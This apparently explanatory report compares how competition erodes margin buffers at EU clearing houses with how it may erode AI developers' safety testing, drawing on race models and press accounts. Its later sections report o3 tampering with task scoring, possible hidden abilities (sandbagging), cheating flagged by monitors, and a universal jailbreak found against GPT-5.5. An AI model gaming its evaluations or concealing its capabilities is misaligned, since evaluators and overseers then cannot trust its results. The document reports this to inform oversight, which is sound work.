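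ESMA was less flexible about rescaling. In the earlier example of three clearing houses that all met a 99% standard, clearing house C used ten years of data but scaled down the price moves from the old crisis to match today's calm market. If a clearing house could calculate its floor that way, the floor would fall to the calm-market margin and no longer keep margins from shrinking. ESMA's guidelines had advised against such techniques since 2018. When ESMA proposed a binding rule against them, clearing houses opposed it more strongly than any other change to the floor. Some asked for a rescaled ten-year model to count as compliance, but ESMA refused.

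It also wanted clearing houses to add crisis data to the ten-year floor if the ten years were too quiet. Volatility tends to return to its long-run average, so a floor based on ten ordinary years is close to that average and too low to soften a big jump.

ESMA sent these amendments to the European Commission in July 2023. Better Regulation's copy, which includes all known changes, still has the original wording of Article 28.

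### What 2020 and 2022 revealed

No EU clearing house had to start default procedures or use its pooled money during the market turmoil of March and April 2020. This is reassuring about the clearing houses' own safety, but the tools were also supposed to protect traders from sudden demands for cash. ESMA couldn't rule out that the surge in margins had spread or amplified the stress. It also found that clearing houses applied the tools in widely different ways.

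The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test, because prices and volatility rose together. Suppose a gas contract is worth €50 and requires 10% margin, or €5. If the price triples to €150 and the margin rate doubles to 20%, the trader must post €30, six times as much. With a 25% buffer, the trader would have started at €6.25, and the margin would still have grown almost fivefold.

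ESMA observed that some margin changes were too large for a 25% buffer, which could run out early and do nothing to soften later increases. Commodity traders and other non-financial companies were under the most pressure, since they often can't borrow cash as quickly as banks. ESMA also said that the underlying model might react too strongly, in which case no tool could absorb the full increase.

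These events don't show which tool is best. To compare the tools under the same conditions, ESMA simulated margins for 12 simple portfolios covering shares, interest rates, bonds, metals, currencies and energy. It measured how suddenly margins rose, how far they fell short of losses, and how much they cost traders. Bigger buffers reduced the shortfalls but raised average and peak margins, and very large ones added little further protection. ESMA used hindsight to release each simulated buffer at the best moment, so real buffers would probably do worse. It kept 25% as the minimum and proposed that each clearing house check whether it needed more.

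A more direct approach would be to limit how fast margins can rise, but ESMA rejected such "speed limits" as potentially harmful, and almost everyone who responded to its consultation agreed. If the law allowed increases of no more than 20% a day, a margin of 4% would take five days to reach roughly 10%. On the first day, the clearing house would hold $480,000 against a position that needed $1 million, and the other members might have to pay if the trader defaulted. Smaller increases during a crisis generally mean less protection, so the extra margin has to be in place before the crisis begins.

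The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO also reviewed margins after the 2020 turmoil. In September 2022 they called for more work in six areas, including how strongly margin models respond to stress and how much clearing houses disclose. ESMA left new disclosure rules on the anti-procyclicality tools to this international work, partly because clearing houses compete globally. In their final report, in January 2025, the committees made the proposals on overrides described earlier. These are relevant to competition because a clearing house could use an override to match a cheaper rival.

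### Comparing margins with losses

The most basic way to find a hidden cut in margins is back-testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2012) requires clearing houses to compare their margins with actual outcomes every day and identify any breaches.

Suppose a supervisor asks questions whenever a portfolio has five or more breaches in a year of 250 trading days. If breaches are independent of each other, the chances of this happening are:

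| Share of days the margin really covers | Expected breaches a year | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.5 | 11% |
| 98% | 5 | 56% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 87% |

The supervisor would probably notice if a clearing house cut its margins to cover only 97% of days, but would miss a cut to 98% in nearly half of all years. A clearing house that had been covering 99.7% of days, as LCH.Clearnet SA aimed to, could reduce its margins by about 15% and still meet a 99% standard. The supervisor might see a couple more breaches a year and have no grounds to object.

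In a calm year, the number of breaches can look normal even though margins have shrunk, so regulators can learn more by looking at when breaches happen. If a model responds properly to risk, a breach should be about equally likely on any day. Grothe and colleagues found that breaches were partly predictable: they were more likely for portfolios with a higher contract value and, at some clearing houses, when the VIX, a measure of expected volatility in American shares, was high. Those clearing houses could have an acceptable number of breaches over the year while charging too little margin on volatile days, when it matters most.

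The size of a breach matters too, but a simple count gives a €1 million shortfall the same weight as a €100 million one. In the same data, the median breach was about €1.3 million, but the average was nearly €21 million because a few were very large.

Clearing houses also publish quarterly figures on their margins and default funds, and they told ESMA that these already include back-testing results. Outsiders can use the figures to follow trends. But most of the figures are totals, so when total margin falls, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is calmer markets, customers closing positions, or the clearing house loosening its model.

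### Which changes a regulator has to approve

A supervisor who sees a model change before it takes effect doesn't have to infer it from breaches. Under EU law, significant changes now need full approval, smaller ones go through a faster procedure, and the most minor need no approval. ESMA's *Draft RTS (under Article 49(5) of EMIR) on the conditions* (2025) sets out how to distinguish these categories, subject to adoption by the European Commission.

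ESMA first proposed treating a change as significant if it raised or lowered a clearing service's total margin by more than 15%. Most respondents, nearly all of them clearing houses, wanted 20%. They argued that the lower threshold would capture immaterial changes and might delay safety improvements, since it applied to increases as well as cuts. ESMA chose 20%, although the only respondent representing clearing members and their clients thought some of the proposed thresholds were already too high.

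Some changes need full approval whatever their size, because they alter the structure of the model. These include:

- switching to a different type of model
- lowering the confidence level
- shortening the time the clearing house assumes it needs to sell a defaulter's position
- replacing one anti-procyclicality tool with another

Under these rules, EMCF's 2009 decision to assume it could sell a defaulter's shares in three days instead of five would need full approval, unless its approved method already prescribed the adjustment according to objective criteria. A clearing house doesn't need approval to increase the confidence level or the selling time, because those changes make the model more conservative.

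ESMA had also planned to treat any change in the period of past data as structural. Most clearing houses replied that the period was only a parameter, and ESMA removed it from the list. The list still includes one related change, introducing a model that rescales old price moves to current volatility, as clearing house C did. Moving from ten years of data to one would now count as significant only if it had a large enough effect. It would easily qualify in the earlier example, where it cut margins by 40%, but moving from ten years to eight might not.

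The smallest changes could be harder to track. A change is exempt from approval if it alters margins and several other measures, such as the size of the default fund, by less than 2%, and the value of collateral by less than 1%. ESMA has pointed out that the law doesn't require exempt changes to be reported afterwards or reviewed later. If supervisors looked at each change separately, a clearing house could lower its margins by about 21% through twelve cuts of 1.9%, even though a single cut of that size would need full approval.

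A clearing house could use the exemption to match a rival's lower margins without attracting attention. No one has shown that any clearing house does this, and back-testing might catch it if margins fell below the standard.

ESMA tried to prevent clearing houses from choosing convenient test dates. Its first proposal would have let them measure the effect of a change over any continuous six months in the past year. One respondent warned that a clearing house could pick a calm period. Another noted that milling wheat has significant deliveries in September and December, and that six well-chosen months could miss both. ESMA settled on 12 dates at monthly intervals from the past two years. These cover every season, but a clearing house might still be able to choose the calmer year.

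A more basic limit of approval is that the law doesn't require it when margin falls without a change to the model. For example, a year of calm prices could lower the margin an approved model sets from 10% to 4%. Regulators rely on the three tools in Article 28 to limit that kind of decline.

### What members can check for themselves

Clearing members have a reason to watch for margin cuts, since they share the losses if another member's margin is too small. ESMA's *Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026) would require clearing houses to give members a detailed description of each margin model, including its confidence level, the period of data it uses, the assumed selling time and any add-ons. Clearing houses would also have to provide back-testing results and explain how they calculate margin when they override the model.

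Members and their clients wanted enough information to reproduce the calculations. Clearing houses objected that this would expose their intellectual property. ESMA tried to balance these concerns and dropped three requirements from its original proposal.

| What ESMA dropped | Why | What members lose |
|---|---|---|
| The sources of the clearing house's prices and other data, and how often it updates them | Nobody had called this important for understanding the model, and ESMA wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens | A way to check whether the model is using suitable, recent data |
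| Results of sensitivity tests, which show how margins respond to different assumptions | Clearing houses doubted that the results were useful and objected to the extra work, and members and clients hadn't mentioned them | A direct view of which settings matter most |
| A rule that margin simulations must use scenarios from the default fund's stress tests | Clearing houses said it would tie two systems together and reduce their flexibility | A link between the margins they see and the crises the default fund has to survive |

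The loss of the sensitivity tests seems the most serious. Members could learn from them, for example, that assuming a sale in two days instead of three cuts margin by 18%, and would then know to watch that setting closely. Members argued so strongly for more detail in general that their silence about these tests is weak evidence that they didn't want them. They will at least be able to compare this year's settings with last year's.

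The margin simulation tool that clearing houses must give their members may turn out to be the best way to detect shrinking margins. It has to calculate margin at current prices and under at least five other scenarios, some historical and some hypothetical. A member could run the same portfolio through the same historical scenario every few months. A fall in margin at current prices, say from 6% to 5%, may only mean that the market is calmer, but a fall under an unchanged crisis scenario, say from 10% to 8%, probably means that the model has changed.

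This depends on good scenarios. Some respondents warned that a stress scenario might have no visible effect on margin. A model that covers 99% of the past 500 days sets margin at roughly the fifth-worst loss, so one extra day of extreme prices barely changes the result. One respondent suggested using scenarios that last several days. Members also could no longer compare the results if a clearing house changed its scenarios.

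Most traders aren't clearing members and won't have direct access to the tool. Clearing houses said they don't know all of their members' clients and worried about data breaches, so clients will have to rely on their banks or brokers for simulations. In a survey by one trade association, 86.5% of clients paid only the clearing house's margin, 10.5% paid that margin plus an extra charge, and 3% paid a margin that their broker calculated with its own model.

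Some of the clients' representatives worried about that last group. They argued that brokers shouldn't compete for business by underestimating the risk of default or by cutting margins too much for offsetting positions, and that regulators hadn't assessed the brokers' models. ESMA proposed that any broker whose margins differ from the clearing house's should tell its clients by how much and why.

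## When does competition make AI developers less careful?

Competition is most likely to make AI developers less careful when the first developer to release a product gains a lasting advantage and others bear most of the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. Economists have studied this mainly with mathematical models, because AI has no equivalent of the daily records they use to study margins at exchanges. The models can show which conditions lead to a race, but not how strong the effect is at real companies.

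### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

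The table applies their formulas to teams whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 and who think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The race gets more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. If the leader knows that its closest rival is 0.3 behind, it has to lower its caution to 0.3 to be sure of winning, since the rival could drop its precautions altogether. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know where it stands is more reluctant to lower its caution, because it might win anyway, which would make the extra risk unnecessary.

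Knowing more about rivals can sometimes lower the risk. Suppose skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5, and two teams each consider the other's success half as good as their own. The risk is 78% if each team knows only its own skill, but 67% if each also knows the other's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

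In this model each team chooses only once, so it can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose a year of work at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. If being ahead of it carries a constant risk of disaster, the outcome depends on the size of that risk:

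- **Below 5% a year**, the firms can't sustain mutual restraint.
- **Between 5% and 10%**, they might race or they might hold back together.
- **Above 10%**, they can hold back together, and a permanent race is no longer stable because a firm would gain by slowing down.

So a 4% annual chance of losing everything, which is hardly small, would not be enough to make these firms slow down.

In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't. Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a large lead before its rival reacts, racing becomes worthwhile.

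This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, but it seems closer to the real situation, since AI developers release models repeatedly and watch each other. It also suggests a problem with undisclosed buffers. A developer might keep a safeguard on the condition that its rivals keep theirs, but it can't set that condition if it doesn't know what safeguards they have.

### Release now or keep testing?

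Developers must decide how long to test each new model before release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled that decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm has a product that may be unsafe, and can either release it in the first period or spend that period testing it.

A firm that releases early finds out whether its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that tests first may catch a fault without harming anyone, and can release in the second period if it finds nothing wrong. But if its rival has already released a safe product, that rival keeps more than half of the market. Choi and colleagues mention several possible reasons for this advantage, including data from early users and the trouble of switching systems.

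The two products' risks are also correlated. AI developers use similar methods, so if one product has a dangerous flaw, the other is more likely to have it too.

To see how this produces a race, suppose two firms each have a product with a 20% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 72% chance that both products are safe. A product that is alone on the market earns its maker $100 million per period if it is safe and costs its maker $450 million if it is unsafe. If both firms are on the market, each makes half the sales, which halves its profit or damages. Testing catches every fault.

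A firm alone on the market that releases early loses an average of $10 million in the first period (0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $450 million). Two firms that wanted to maximize their combined profit would both wait. The table shows what each firm expects to earn over the two periods, depending on how much of the market a firm that releases early keeps if both products are safe.

| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | Only one releases early | Both release early | Result |
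|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $44m each | $38m for the early firm, $40m for the other | $39m each | Both wait |
| 60% | $44m each | $41m for the early firm, $37m for the other | $39m each | Both wait, or both release early |
| 70% | $44m each | $48m for the early firm, $30m for the other | $39m each | Both release early |

At 70%, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both end up with $39 million instead of $44 million, and there is a 28% chance that at least one releases an unsafe product that testing would have caught.

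At 60%, fear that a rival will release early is enough to cause the race. The larger market share is worth about $7 million to a firm that releases early. If its rival waits, releasing early costs the firm $10 million on average in the first period, so it prefers to wait too. If its rival releases early, the two firms split the expected loss, so releasing early costs the firm only $5 million and is the better choice. Because each firm would wait if it were sure the other would, a believable announcement of plans to wait might be enough to prevent the race at 60%. At 70%, both firms would have a reason to break their word.

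Correlated risks make a race more likely. A head start pays off only if both products are safe, because otherwise there is no competitor to keep out in the second period. If the early firm keeps 65% of the market, its head start is worth $9.6 million when the risks are independent, slightly less than the $10 million it expects to lose by going first. When the risks are perfectly correlated, the head start is worth $12 million and both firms release early.

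### Waiting for the other firm to go first

Firms can also wait too long when the safety of their products is correlated. If two products are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's.

Suppose tests miss one fault in five, an unsafe product costs its maker $600 million, and a firm that releases early keeps only 55% of the market. The chance that the products are unsafe is still 20%. If one firm releases early, it expects to earn $4 million, while the other waits to see what happens and expects $36 million. If both wait, each expects about $18 million. Neither wants to go first, so both wait, although their combined expected profit would be $40 million if at least one released early, compared with about $37 million if both wait.

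This delay is a mistake only in terms of the two firms' combined profit. If the firms would pay for only a small part of the harm, the public might be better off because they waited. Choi and colleagues found that when the possible harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off if neither firm releases early.

In this model, competition does most of its harm when the risk is moderate and releasing early is a moderately bad bet. If the risk is low enough, releasing early makes sense even without a competitor, and if it is very high, nobody releases early anyway.

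### What liability can and can't fix

For a firm with no competitors, Choi and colleagues worked out how much of the harm it should have to pay for. Its incentives match society's when:

(harm − liability) ÷ liability = consumer benefit ÷ profit

Suppose a safe product would bring the firm a profit of 2 and consumers a benefit of 6, while an unsafe one would cause harm of 100. The firm would receive a quarter of the total benefit, so it should be liable for a quarter of the harm, or 25. Ignoring what it could learn from testing or early release, the firm would then release the product whenever the chance of harm was below about 7.4%, which is also the best cutoff for society. If the firm had to pay the full 100, it would not release the product at any risk above 2%, and consumers would miss out on products worth having.

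Now suppose the firm has a competitor, and each firm's product has an 8% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. Testing would catch every fault, so society would be better off if both firms waited. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 0.16 (0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 25 = −0.16). But if an early firm keeps 60% of the market, its head start is worth about 0.17, which outweighs the loss, so both firms release early.

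Liability of 25 doesn't prevent this because each firm still wants the head start, which comes at its rival's expense and adds nothing to their combined profit or to society's benefit. Raising liability to 30 would stop this particular race, but a firm without a competitor would then hold back a product with a 7% risk, even though releasing it would benefit society on balance.

Choi and colleagues recommended encouraging more variety in how developers build their systems and making a head start less valuable, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download. They thought direct regulation might be needed where fear of missing out drives the race. Their model covers when firms release a product, but not how much they spend on making it safe.

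### More rivals and less spending on safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

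Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, they may use some of the extra money or computing power to improve safety. A policy restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few developers, according to UChicago Harris's article about the paper (2026). Two of the economists work at Harris, the university's public policy school.

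The result about the number of firms depends on how the model works. In Polborn's (2025) earlier model of a dangerous race, the danger required at least two competitors, but adding more made all of them less reckless.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, above a certain number of firms, developers keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an invented example, three firms are racing, and whoever wins, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $120 billion. Without a catastrophe, the winner gains $100 billion and the others get nothing. Even the winner loses $10 billion on average (0.5 × $100 billion − 0.5 × $120 billion).

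All three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others continue still expects to lose $60 billion, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway. If it stays and has a one in three chance of winning, it expects to lose about $43 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of race, argues similarly that a disaster that would hurt everyone equally does not affect any competitor's decision.

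This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. They may sincerely want rules that would slow everyone down and still see no point in stopping alone.

### Does it help if one developer slows down?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think competition can make AI developers less careful. If a firm credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should feel less pressure and slow down too, which could leave all the firms better off.

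Gan (2026) is less optimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, only part of each AI developer's value depends on winning the race. When one of three developers slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for winning is more than three times the value each company would have without it. With four developers, the prize has to be more than eight times that value. Below those levels, the others speed up. One company's restraint can still reduce the danger, but by much less than a rule that binds everyone.

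Even a rule requiring every developer to devote more computing power to safety could lose some of its effect. In Gan's baseline, each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety and 50% for research on making its models more capable. If a rule raised safety's share to 25%, developers would raise research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, a large improvement, but the faster race would cancel part of the benefit. These figures show the direction of the effect more than its size. Gan took the initial 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it from data, and in his model developers earn nothing from serving customers, which makes it easy for them to shift computing power into research.

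### How AI safety buffers differ from margin

Safety buffers can shrink unnoticed more easily at an AI developer than at a clearing house. A clearing house measures margin in money and compares it with losses every day, but an AI developer's safety buffers have no common unit. If a company shortened its testing by two weeks and added a new filter, even its own managers might not know whether its models had become more or less safe. Evidence also builds up more slowly. A clearing house can learn from frequent margin breaches within a year that its margins are too low, but an AI developer could operate with thin safeguards for years before a serious accident.

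But cutting a buffer that customers can't see is also a poor way to compete for them. Traders could compare Osaka's 30% margin with Singapore's 15% and calculate what they would save by moving. An AI company's customers aren't charged separately for safety testing, so cutting a buffer wins business only if they notice some result, such as an earlier release, a lower price or fewer refusals. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on testing time and on filters that are expensive to run or that block harmless requests. It should matter less for cheap precautions that don't affect the product.

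Competition is also more likely to erode safety margins in AI because developers don't share each other's losses, as clearing members do. They have no common fund for paying each other's victims. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, much of the harm falls on people who never chose the model or its safeguards.

A catastrophe would also hurt the developers, but that only partly restrains them. In Gan's model, each of three companies takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, much as a clearing house with little capital takes into account only a small part of its possible losses.

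Competition is less likely to erode the safeguards that benefit AI developers' own customers, who may sometimes pay for them. The large dealers who seemed to prefer safer clearing houses had their own money at risk. Similarly, a bank that uses an AI model to answer its customers' questions has good reason to pay more for one that doesn't leak their data. It has much less reason to pay for filters that stop strangers from getting help with biological weapons.

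Demand for safety can even encourage early release. Choi and colleagues point out that an early firm's larger market share may partly reflect what customers will pay for a product that has proved safe in use. If releasing a product is the main way to prove it safe, customers who want a proven product reward whoever releases first.

Mistakes may also be harder to undo in AI. A clearing house that has cut margins too far can raise them again, but a developer that has let people download a model's weights can't get all the copies back. Choi and colleagues' assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage doesn't hold in that case. Losing the option of stopping the harm later should make a sensible developer more careful before release. But if competition still pushes it to release too soon, the consequences can last much longer than those of a margin cut.

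The strength of the pressure may depend most on how long a lead lasts. A clearing house with lower margins can attract trades, but a competitor can match the cut. An AI developer with a better model can use it to help build the next one, and might pull further ahead each time. Choi and colleagues consider this a real source of first-mover advantage, but they cite research suggesting that the benefit of user data may be weak when competitors can get similar data or when more of it stops improving the model. The size of the first-mover advantage matters a great deal in their framework. In the example with damages of $450 million, firms wait if a head start is worth five percentage points of market share, and race if it is worth twenty.

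## Have AI developers cut safety testing to release sooner?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has cut safety testing a lot. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only a week or two with several of the company's models in 2025 and 2026. Competition is a likely reason. However, OpenAI also automated many of its tests and started releasing models more often, and it hasn't published the records that would show how much each of these three factors mattered. There is much less evidence about other developers.

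### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test new models for dangers. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who was testing a model at the time called the change "reckless", and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety and pointed to its automated tools and tests of nearly final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

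The longer tests had been useful. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a source who said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. A two-week test might have missed them. The article also repeats a claim that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before its safety team had run the tests. If that is true, OpenAI set the launch date first and had to fit the tests around it.

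"Six months" and "days" may not be comparable, because the first could cover all testing of GPT-4, while the second is the time that particular testers had. The best-documented case from 2025 is less extreme than "days" suggests. According to OpenAI's system card, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent 15 days on the o3 and o4-mini models, though that is still only about a twelfth of six months.

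METR called these 15 days a "relatively short time". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had used only simple software to run the models and expected more effort to produce higher scores. METR still caught o3 cheating. The model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task that asked it to make a program run faster. But METR couldn't rule out that o3 was hiding some of its abilities.

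### Missing and late safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also reported that other companies had published reports months after a release or not at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told them that this was becoming a pattern, even though the companies themselves had promised the reports.

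A missing report doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions evaluations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4, but the list of evaluation reports on METR's website includes neither. However, METR may have tested them only after they came out, too late to affect the release.

OpenAI has since published at least some of its system cards promptly. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, the day of the release, but corrected some of the card's health results 19 days later because it had set up the tests wrongly. Corrections like this may mean that a company was in a hurry, but they also suggest that it checks its results.

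### How long outside testers get

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days with a model, down from weeks. Testers also often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. The article didn't link these complaints to particular models, so they are hard to check.

The table lists some of the access outside testers had before a release. "Not stated" means the developer's or tester's account describes the work but not how long it took.

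| Model | Outside tester | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Preliminary tests, plus some of OpenAI's own results |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Early versions, plus some of OpenAI's own results |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and UK government institutes | Not stated | Deception, hacking, biological and chemical risks, autonomy |
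| GPT-5, August 2025 | Several groups | Not stated in OpenAI's summary | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards or with visible reasoning |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Two versions, with visible reasoning |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Two early versions, with biology filters off |
| GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes | Not stated | Biology and hacking; the UK institute couldn't verify the final safeguards |
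| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | Not stated | Ability to do AI research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final version, a "railfree" version and visible reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Not stated | Whether it exceeds its instructions or falsifies data |

The stated times are all far below six months, but they don't keep falling. METR had GPT-4.5 for about a week, according to a METR post preserved on Longterm Wiki, and had longer with the next two models for which it gives a time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked on GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. The big drop seems to have come before 2025. Access may have shrunk again since, as the testers told Axios, but the accounts of the latest models in the table give no durations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s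 GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes what two outside testers found but not how long either test lasted.

All but one of the rows are about OpenAI, so they can't show whether its competitors also cut testing. OpenAI may look worse than companies that have published less.

### Two weeks can be less than it sounds

METR lost much of its time for testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, according to its log. It received an early version on November 4, 2025, and on November 7 it received the version that became final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later and published the final report on November 19. It therefore collected most of its results in a week or less, although the evaluation officially took two weeks.

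A limit on how fast testers can use the model can take up several more days. METR checked 385 of the model's task attempts for cheating, and allowed up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt. If the average attempt uses 10 million tokens and the developer allows 2 million tokens a minute, a single tester could run all 385 in about 32 hours. Four testers sharing that allowance equally would each need more than five days to run the same number, and a bug like the one in November would mean starting again.

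A tester may also run out of time to check the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past its safeguards on hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model anyway. Since the first jailbreak took six hours to find, a useful second check probably wouldn't have taken months. Transformer didn't explain why AISI couldn't complete the check, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was rushing to beat a competitor.

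### Did automated tests make up for the lost time?

Automated tests can do more in a day than people can. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company and counted signs of serious misbehavior, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If a model misbehaves on one task in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while running 54,000 tasks raises the chance above 99%. OpenAI also used other AI models to attack Astra's safeguards, some of which adapted their approach to Astra's answers.

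This works only if the test can detect the problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a person would need for software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable. Automated tools can flag suspected cheating, but people still have to check it. In the Codex-Max evaluation, an automated monitor flagged 27 attempts, and METR's staff decided that 14 were cheating.

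Tests also stop being useful when models do too well on them. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. To decide whether the model could replace junior researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Running the old tests faster wouldn't have helped, and harder ones are expensive. One testing company told Axios that to build a harder hacking test, it would need to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

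Automation is therefore a good explanation for why OpenAI's own routine tests take less time, but it doesn't explain well why outside testers get less time. A developer that can finish its own tests overnight could still give METR a month, and the only obvious drawback would be a later release.

### Were the new models only a small step up?

A tester who already knows the previous model can focus on what has changed. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That 18% increase is well within the margin of error. METR called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement", and two weeks of testing seems reasonable for a model like that.

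OpenAI has also been releasing models more often. METR's list of evaluations has no OpenAI model between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, but it has six reports on OpenAI's models from August 2024 through August 2025. The additional releases probably didn't make up for the shorter testing of each model. Two weeks for each of the six would total 12 weeks, less than half the time that GPT-4 alone received.

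Small increases in capability also add up. Four increases of 18% nearly double what a model can do, but a tester who compares each model only with the last might never see a reason to worry. METR tried to address this by estimating how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months, and judged that the risk would still be low if progress followed the existing trend.

This explanation doesn't work for o3, the model METR complained about having little time to test. METR found that o3 was more capable than any other public model and had improved faster than past trends predicted. If OpenAI had matched its testing to the size of each advance, o3 should have had more time than usual.

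### What would show that competition was the cause

Abruzzo and Park could separate the effect of a competitor's margins on CME from the effect of volatility because margins and prices are public. A similar study of AI developers would need data for each model on when testing began, which tests the company planned, which it dropped, and whether it moved the release date.

If automation were the main cause of shorter testing, testing time should fall whether or not a competitor is close to a release, and users shouldn't find more serious faults afterwards. If smaller gains in capability were the cause, a model with a big gain should still get a long test. If competition were the cause, testing should get shorter when a competitor is close to a release, even for a model with a big gain. The most convincing evidence would be a company dropping planned tests and bringing a release forward days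 after a competitor's announcement.

The Financial Times report is the closest thing to this in public. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to speed up releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources may well have known the reason, but they were anonymous and some were unhappy with the company. The GPT-4o launch party is evidence of a fixed deadline, which a company might set for many reasons.

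Testing may also have moved earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important moment, because a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass certain tests before its staff can use them widely. A developer that does more of its testing at these earlier stages can shorten the final testing period before release without reducing safety. However, an outside tester who gets the model only at the end would still have less time to test it.

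Testers have reasons not to complain publicly. Companies give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that its contracts require testers to get OpenAI's approval before publishing research from their testing. METR did say that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report hadn't changed the report's conclusions. But if a tester doesn't mention a lack of time, that is weak evidence that it had enough.

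### Models held back and a pause in training

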